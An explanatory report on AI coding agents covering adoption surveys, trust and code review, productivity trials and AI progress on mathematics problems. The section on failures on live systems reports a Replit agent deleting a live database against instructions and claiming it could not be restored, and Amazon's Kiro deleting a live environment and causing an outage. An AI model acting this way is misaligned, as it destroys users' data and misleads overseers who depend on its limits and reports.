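JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code's share of developers rose from 18% in January to 39%, and Codex's from 3% to 16%. Copilot, which can now also work as an agent, fell from 29% to 21% over a year.

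JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers so that its own customers wouldn't count too heavily, but 90% may still be high. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 65.9% of those who answered the question about use said they used coding assistants or agents, and 17.2% used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither figure disproves the other.

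Developers who use an agent every week may still do some of the coding themselves. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers attributed about 47% of their code from the previous month to agents alone, 38% to their own work with some AI help, and 27% to writing by hand.

The three averages add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Someone whose code was 85% agent-written, 10% assisted and 5% manual would count as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%. Scaling the averages down to total 100% gives agents a share of about 42%. Only 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. The figure was 32% to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, but 16% in Europe and the UK.

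Some companies give much higher figures for themselves.

| Company | What it reports | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% written by AI | New code |
| Anthropic | Over 80% written by Claude | Code merged in May 2026 |
| Uber | Over 70% from agents | Pull requests |
| Spotify | No code written by hand since December 2025 | The company's most senior engineers |

Uber's figure comes from a technical note of August 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* points out that it doesn't mean agents write 70% of Uber's code, because pull requests vary widely in size. If agents make seven one-line changes and people make three 1,000-line changes, agents account for 70% of the pull requests but about 0.2% of the code. Spotify's co-chief executive made the company's claim to investors in February, according to Buntz's *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (2026). Google and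 Anthropic sell coding models, so they have a reason to publish high numbers.

Buntz also cites an independent measurement, published in *Science*, which put the AI-assisted share of new Python code from the United States on GitHub at 29% by late 2024, up from about 5% in 2022. That was before most engineers had agents. The company figures for 2026 are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. They also don't measure how carefully people read the code. Engineers could still read every line at a company where AI writes 80% of the code.

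### What engineers say about trust

Surveys that ask about trust directly find much less of it. In a survey with over 49,000 responses by Stack Overflow (2025), the question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, even though more of them were using AI. The share who trusted its accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

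People who used AI more often also trusted it more. Stack Overflow (2026) later reported that 49% of daily users in the same survey trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience with the tools may build trust, or people who already trust them may use them more.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey ran from June to August and received 30,903 responses. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews. These answers aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, so they can't show whether trust rose after November 2025. Our World in Data warns that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells companies a knowledge base meant to make AI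 answers more trustworthy.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work and found that 96% didn't fully trust AI code to work correctly. The survey also found that 48% *always* check AI code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). The rest may check it most of the time, or leave it for a reviewer to check later, so ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* is too harsh in reporting that nearly half of developers don't check AI code.

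The most recent of these surveys is from LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, and was sponsored by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. It questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished. Kerner (2026), in VentureBeat's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. Some of the others were presumably fairly confident, and engineers don't always understand their colleagues' code either, but the result suggests that many people approve AI code without being sure how it works.

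Experienced developers tend to rate AI solutions lower relative to their own. In JetBrains' full report of November 2026, which had 28,945 respondents, 60% of developers with one or two years of experience thought the AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than theirs, against 47% of those with 16 years or more, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Yet in JetBrains' summer survey, senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write most of their code. Perhaps they can delegate more safely because they find it easier to spot a bad solution.

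### Types, tests and AI reviewers

In a well-run project, a change goes through several checks before and after it reaches customers. Suppose an agent has written a fix for the billing program in the earlier example, which rounds each price when it should round the invoice's total.

The easiest check is to run a type checker, which confirms before the code runs that each value is of the kind the code expects. If the agent has put a customer's name where a price should go, or called a function that doesn't exist, the checker will usually reject the change within seconds. But it won't catch a result of $6.36 that should be $6.35, since both are valid amounts of money.

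A test that expects $6.35 will catch that mistake. Tests are good at showing that a change has broken something that used to work, but they miss faults in code that no test covers, as with the refunds. Engineers interviewed for GitHub's *The executive's guide* considered tests necessary but not sufficient, and also tried to keep each change small enough to review properly.

Next, many teams have a language model read the change and comment on it. An AI reviewer can detect that the refund code contains the same calculation, or that an error message reveals a customer's address, even if no one has written a test for either. The practice is already common in open source. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 Python projects. AI reviewers also raise false alarms, and 74% of LeadDev's respondents always or usually have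 a person verify what the tool flags.

An AI reviewer can't check code against what the finance department wanted unless someone has written it down. It may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Suppose that tests miss 20 of every 100 faults and an AI reviewer misses half of all faults. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, about 10 faults get past both checks. If the reviewer misses every fault that the tests miss, all 20 get through.

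This is a reason to worry that 47% of LeadDev's respondents work at organisations where coding agents review their own code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner that he wouldn't rely on the agent that wrote the code to do the final check. A team can reduce the risk by using a different model for the review, or by hiding the first agent's reasoning from the reviewer, as Sumner did when he moved Bun to Rust.

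In a study of 470 open-source pull requests, CodeRabbit counted about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human-written ones, including more logic errors and more security problems. CodeRabbit sells a service that finds such issues, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### Human review

A person who knows the business can catch the most serious mistake, which is solving the wrong problem well. An engineer on the billing team might remember that German customers' invoices follow a different rounding rule, which appears nowhere in the code or the request. Reviewers can also object that a change works but will make later changes harder, as the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR often did when they rejected ones that had passed the tests.

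In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said that they understand the intent of a change without following every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which automated checks have usually already confirmed. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the overall design and how much else would break if it failed.

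The main difficulty in checking AI code is how much of it there is. Half the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had also grown larger. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45%, while 38% said reviews had become slower and 25% said they had become faster. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that nobody can read it all line by line, "so people skim". His company sells a code review tool, but JetBrains' November report also found that 58% of developers spend more time reviewing AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), named for the same problem, followed developers at one company for 28 months, by which time AI tools wrote most of their code.

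AI code can also be harder to review than its length suggests. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) says that bugs are harder to spot because the code looks polished. Reviewers know to look more closely at untidy code from a junior colleague, but an agent's mistakes are often in code that looks tidy. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

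In LeadDev's survey, 14% of respondents said that their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI code and apply them consistently. Most organisations leave the decision to each team or apply their guidelines unevenly. Respondents also disagree about who is responsible for AI code. If one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable and 14% the person who approved it.

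### Whether agents make reviewers careless

People who supervise a reliable machine often stop paying attention, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), a paper for the software engineering conference ESEM, tested whether this happens to programmers. It compared 11 measures of the work of 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after AI agents arrived.

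Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like complacency. But Awan also had a control group of 228 developers from projects with no agent activity, and calculated

effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

Suppose reviewers in projects with agents went from five comments per change to three. If reviewers in the control projects also went from five to three, the effect of agents is −2 − (−2), or zero. Awan found roughly this pattern. Because review became looser in the control projects too, Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

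The developers who worked with agents put in as much coding effort as before, and did slightly better on all three measures of testing. Their pull request descriptions grew 76.8% longer, the only large effect in the study. Awan concludes that there is no evidence that developers reduce their effort when they work with agents.

I put less weight on the longer descriptions, because agents readily write long ones. The control group may also include agent users, since a developer who uses an agent on a laptop and submits the result under their own name may leave no trace on GitHub. If many control developers did that, the calculation would subtract part of the effect it was meant to measure. The study is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, which would have counted the whole change as an effect of agents. But it doesn't show that review is as careful as it used to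 be, since review became less thorough in both groups.

Knowing that AI wrote a piece of code may help engineers check it. *AIDev* (2026), which describes the collection of agent-written pull requests that Awan used, cites experiments in which developers searched and checked more when they knew this. The developers also found the work more mentally demanding, so the extra care may be hard to keep up all day.

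### Staged release and monitoring

Companies often release a change to a small share of customers first, and extend it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This can catch faults that depend on real data or heavy traffic. For example, a program may work on ten test invoices but run out of memory on a million real ones. If the old version is still available, engineers can switch back within minutes.

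A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the billing company sends 100,000 invoices a day, a change affects 1% of customers at first, and it gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong. The trial group receives about 1,000 invoices a day, so the chance that even one wrong invoice goes out on the first day is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

After full release, about ten customers a day would get a wrong invoice.

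Monitoring continues as long as the program runs. Software counts crashes, slow responses and failed payments, and alerts an engineer when a number looks unusual. Monitoring works best for faults that make a program stop or slow down. An invoice that is wrong by one cent causes no crash, and the company may hear about it only when a customer complains. To catch it sooner, someone would have to add a check that compares the invoices with an independent calculation.

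The engineer who gets the alert then has to find the fault in code that perhaps nobody has read closely. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, in which the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Agents can also help with debugging. Uber has them analyse alerts and fix bugs, with engineers still approving some of the steps.

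Few companies seem to know how many defects reach their customers. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track these defects, compared with 30% for token use. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI, and that code churn, roughly the amount of recent code that gets rewritten or deleted, rose by 861%. This is only indirect evidence of failures, because some churn is harmless when an agent can rewrite discarded code in minutes.

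### Failures on live systems

Two of the best-known failures involved agents that could change a live system directly. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. According to the agent's messages, the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones.

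The second involved professional engineers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour outage of a service that cloud customers in part of China use to track their costs. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had wider permissions than intended. It has since required a second person to review such access.

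Tests and code review do little to prevent this kind of failure, because the agent acts before anyone can review its plan. Amazon is right that a careless person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, so a permission that rarely caused trouble when only people had it becomes riskier. Limited access, required approval for deletions and tested backups offer more protection.

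### Which work engineers trust to agents

Engineers now use AI for important software as well as for experiments, though less often where mistakes would do more harm. In Sonar's survey, 88% of developers used it for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for products that customers use and 58% for internal software that the business depends on.

The amount of checking the code gets changes more. CodeRabbit's chief executive says that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip review until their record improves. He would send any change that affects payments, access rights or database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the system, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

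This is close to what Stack Overflow's respondents said in 2026. Many engineers trust an agent to produce a draft worth checking, and trust the code once it has passed checks they consider reliable. Far fewer trust it unchecked, and mostly for work where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. An agent's change to the colour of a button can reasonably go out after the tests pass, but a change to how the company rounds its invoices should wait for review by someone who knows how customers expect to be billed.

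## Whether AI makes professional engineers more productive

An engineer who gets an AI draft in minutes may spend so long checking and correcting it that writing the code by hand would have been quicker. METR measured the overall effect in a randomised trial in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most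 developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

The comparison group was therefore tasks that the same developers did without AI. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting one job into three pull requests or writing longer code couldn't improve the result for AI. Studies that count output have trouble ruling out these effects.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed it had taken about 80. METR also asked economists and machine learning researchers to predict the result, and they expected 61 and 62 minutes respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation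 of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

METR also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. The table gives all five likely explanations and some of the others.

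| Possible explanation | What METR found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI | They forecast a 24% saving and still believed in a 20% saving afterwards | Likely |
| They knew the code very well | AI slowed them more on tasks they knew better | Likely |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers said AI did worse in such code | Likely |
| The AI was unreliable | They accepted under 44% of what it generated, and most made major changes to clean up its code | Likely |
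| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers reported this | Likely |
| They needed more practice with Cursor | No clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours | Unclear |
| They overused AI because of the experiment | Those who said so slowed down about as much as the rest | Unclear |
| AI tempted them to do more than the task required | 47% more code per forecast hour, but less slowdown among those who reported doing more | Unclear |
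| The models were out of date | Most used the best models then available | Unlikely |
| They used AI when they shouldn't have | 3 cases in 54 recordings | Unlikely |

With only 16 developers, METR couldn't test each explanation properly, and it calls this part of the work speculative. It also warns against applying the result to other settings. The data are compatible with large gains on small new projects, and an earlier trial found a large gain on one such project. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and Becker and colleagues report that those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. But the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass and didn't have to fit it into an old codebase.

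### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
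| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish a speedup.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had left out some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

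Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to ten minutes each, so it saves 100 minutes out of 600, or about 17%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

The study had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. One didn't finish any of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

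*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. This supports METR's view of the bias, since developers were most likely to hold back those tasks. METR believes that AI helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

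METR then published a survey in May 2026, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. These self-reports are weak evidence, because the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Both articles wrongly suggest that the second trial never took place.

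### A company that set out to double its output

Studies of developers' ordinary work avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but they don't assign AI use at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

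Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To allow for this, the researchers used the same kind of before-and-after calculation as Awan, and their control group was colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. The sample included 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

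By this method, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

The main reason to doubt this inference is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Someone who took up Claude Code in a burst of enthusiasm may have changed other habits in the same month. Productive developers also use AI more because they write more code. The estimates also depend on the statistical method, ranging from about 14% to 42% when averaged over the whole period after adoption.

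The researchers found little sign that developers inflated their counts to meet the target, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The paper also cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The study compares these weeks with the same engineers' other weeks, so a busy week could explain both the heavier AI use and the extra pull requests.

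### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the extra code produced with AI ended up in released software. They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, for agents that a developer supervises in real time, and for agents that work alone and return a pull request. The table adds the three effects.

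| Weekly output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. These totals combine figures from different groups of developers, those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because the researchers couldn't isolate those agents' contribution.

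Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The main threat to this comparison is that people tend to pick up a new tool when they are starting a busy period. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Activity also jumped after developers adopted those tools, but the effect soon faded to about 23% for one and to nothing for the other. Developers who adopted supervised agents still showed a 109% gain in commits after 21 to 30 weeks, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that gain.

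They also counted new apps in four online stores. Since mid-2025, new apps have increased sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a little in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. They compared each store only with its own earlier months, so other changes in the market could have affected the result. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

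The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. At the software company, output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but the researchers couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch declined and levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that the model mattered more than practice.

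### Amdahl's law and the bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, explains why a large gain in writing code can produce a small gain in finished software. If writing code takes a share p of the work and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If writing code is 40% of the work and becomes 5 times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47, times faster. A feature that took 100 hours would take 68, because the 40 hours of coding would shrink to 8 and the other 60 would stay the same. Even if the code appeared instantly, the feature would still take 60 hours, so the job could never become more than about 1.67 times faster.

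The share varies between jobs. On his blog, Dubach (2026) estimates it at 25% to 35%, which would lower the factor from 1.47 to between 1.25 and 1.39. Demirer and colleagues' results roughly fit his range. If developers write code 2.8 times faster and finish software 1.3 times faster, the formula gives a share of about 36%.

Amdahl's law assumes that engineers can put the time they save into the rest of the job. Demirer and colleagues use a model in which the human effort at later stages stays fixed. If the amount of code rises by a factor A, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

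(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the code it receives, and σ is how easily extra code can replace human effort. With σ at 0.5, this is the same as Amdahl's formula, so a θ of 0.4 and five times the code again give 1.47. The researchers estimate σ at only 0.25, which brings the result down to 1.18. In other words, five times the code does little good if the same few people have to review it. (Agents also tend to write longer code for the same job, so part of the drop between lines and releases may not be a bottleneck at all.)

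Review is the best-documented bottleneck, and engineers' survey answers also suggest it is one. At the software company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. The company coped mainly by having AI review more pull requests, raising the share from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

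Open-source projects also skip reviews. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, AI pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

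In addition to reviewing code, someone has to decide what to build, make the pieces work together and prepare a release. Evidence from the app stores suggests that the number of new programs people will try is another limit.

### Code quality after adoption

The software company's records show no sudden drop in quality, though faster work could have left more faults to fix later. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly compared with the company's earlier months. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

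The main concern is that the company decides which changes to label as AI-written, and may label safe ones more often. Both measures also miss faults that nobody has reported yet and code that works but is hard to change. Less reassuringly, bug-fixing pull requests grew faster than pull requests overall among developers using AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from AI code.

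Other studies cited in the same paper disagree about the longer term. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by some of the same researchers, applied a similar method to open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found a short-term gain in speed but a lasting increase in code complexity. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that developers rewrite or delete agent-written code more than other code. By contrast, *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment in which developers modified code that other people had written with AI, found no penalty. Awan's finding that developers test slightly more after agents arrive is also mildly encouraging, though it concerns their habits rather than the number of defects.

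### Who gains

For experts working in code they know well, the only reliable result is the slowdown found in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. METR's second trial suggests a speedup but doesn't establish one. At the software company, the estimated effect of adopting AI was a rise in output of about 12% in projects from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance. AI may well make these experts more productive now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

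The evidence is better for new projects. The same company's developers gained about 44% in projects from 2022 or later, and this time the difference from older projects is statistically significant. But the newer projects also use more modern technology, which may suit AI better regardless of a project's age.

The effect on newcomers is harder to assess because they may be new to programming or only to a codebase. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, less experienced workers gained most from AI in writing and customer support, but Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that in programming the gains went mostly to experienced developers. At the company, the gain was similar from ordinary engineers up to the most senior. In Demirer and colleagues' study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active developers and 62%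 among the most active, but the least active started from less than one commit a week, so a few extra commits were a large percentage increase. An agent that can search and explain code should help an experienced engineer who has just joined a project, but neither of METR's trials tested this.

The best estimate for whole firms is the company's 1.46, which the study treats as an upper bound because conditions there were unusually favourable. The company placed no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new projects and pushed hard for adoption. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The study didn't measure what the extra changes did for customers, so it doesn't show whether they were worth the money.

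## Mathematics from competition answers to open problems

Until about 2024, most tests of AI in mathematics required a numerical answer, such as the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000. A proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² is harder to grade, because many different proofs are correct and one wrong step can invalidate any of them. A mathematician has to read the proof unless it is written in Lean, which lets a computer check it. With an open problem, nobody knows beforehand whether the statement is true.

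Secondary-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Two years later, models were solving open problems.

### Written proofs at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. Contestants get three problems a day for two days and write a proof for each, often several pages long, according to Scientific American. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

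In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with reinforcement learning and wrote its proofs in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold and enough for a silver medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, a former olympiad gold medallist, graded the solutions. Contestants have nine hours in total, but the systems took up to three days on a single problem.

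A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold level, reading the problems and writing their proofs in ordinary English. Each model solved five problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points. OpenAI's model had no tools, internet access or Lean, according to a discussion in the Lean community (2025), though it wasn't clear how much computation it used. Google gave its model extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general tips for the olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's for the company. Grok 4, then publicly available, scored 11.9%.

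AI companies claimed perfect scores in 2026, which is only one more problem solved than in 2025. A company's claim is also weaker evidence than a grade from the coordinators.

First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, was closer to research. Entrants had a week to run their models on ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Experts had already solved the problems, but at least two had been open for years before that, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI also noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

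### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath still uses final answers that a program can check, but its problems are much harder. They are new and mostly private, and range from advanced undergraduate mathematics to current research, according to systems-analysis.ru. In early tests, every model solved less than 2% of them, downes.ca reports. Epoch added the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems.

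In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. An error in a question or its stored answer can make the program reject a correct solution. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or about 42 of the 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

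The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to pass, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others. But Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI, which makes Astra, funded the original benchmark. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Open problems are a better test in both respects, because nobody has the answer in advance and the model has to supply a proof.

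### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, often with a small cash prize. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. It now lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 are still open. Some are central to a whole field, while others attracted almost no attention. Most are in number theory or in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. These areas have been more accessible to language models than others, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

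In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake that Christmas. They posted an AI proof for problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

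Barreto and Price had more success on 4 January 2026 with problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. GPT-5.2 Pro found the solution, a second AI tool confirmed the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The pair had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Price then had a fresh chat check each solution, and repeated this until one seemed to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself.

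Google DeepMind's researchers worked through the list more systematically. In January, a team used Gemini to evaluate 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. In May, another team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

### The unit distance problem

If you put four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, four of the six pairs are exactly 1 apart. If you squash the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles, five pairs are exactly 1 apart. In 1946, Erdős asked how the largest possible number of such pairs grows with the number of points, n.

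A row of n points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives more. Each point is then exactly 1 away from the points five steps along its row or column, and from any point three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges has 12 such partners, which makes about 6n pairs in a large grid.

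With the best spacing for each n, Erdős's grids give

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent shrinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must shrink towards 1 for any arrangement of points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(4/3), but mathematicians made little further progress on either side, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

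In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. With this exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs per point rises tenfold only when the number of points increases by a factor of about 10⁷¹. But Erdős's question was about growth without limit, and any fixed δ eventually beats his grids.

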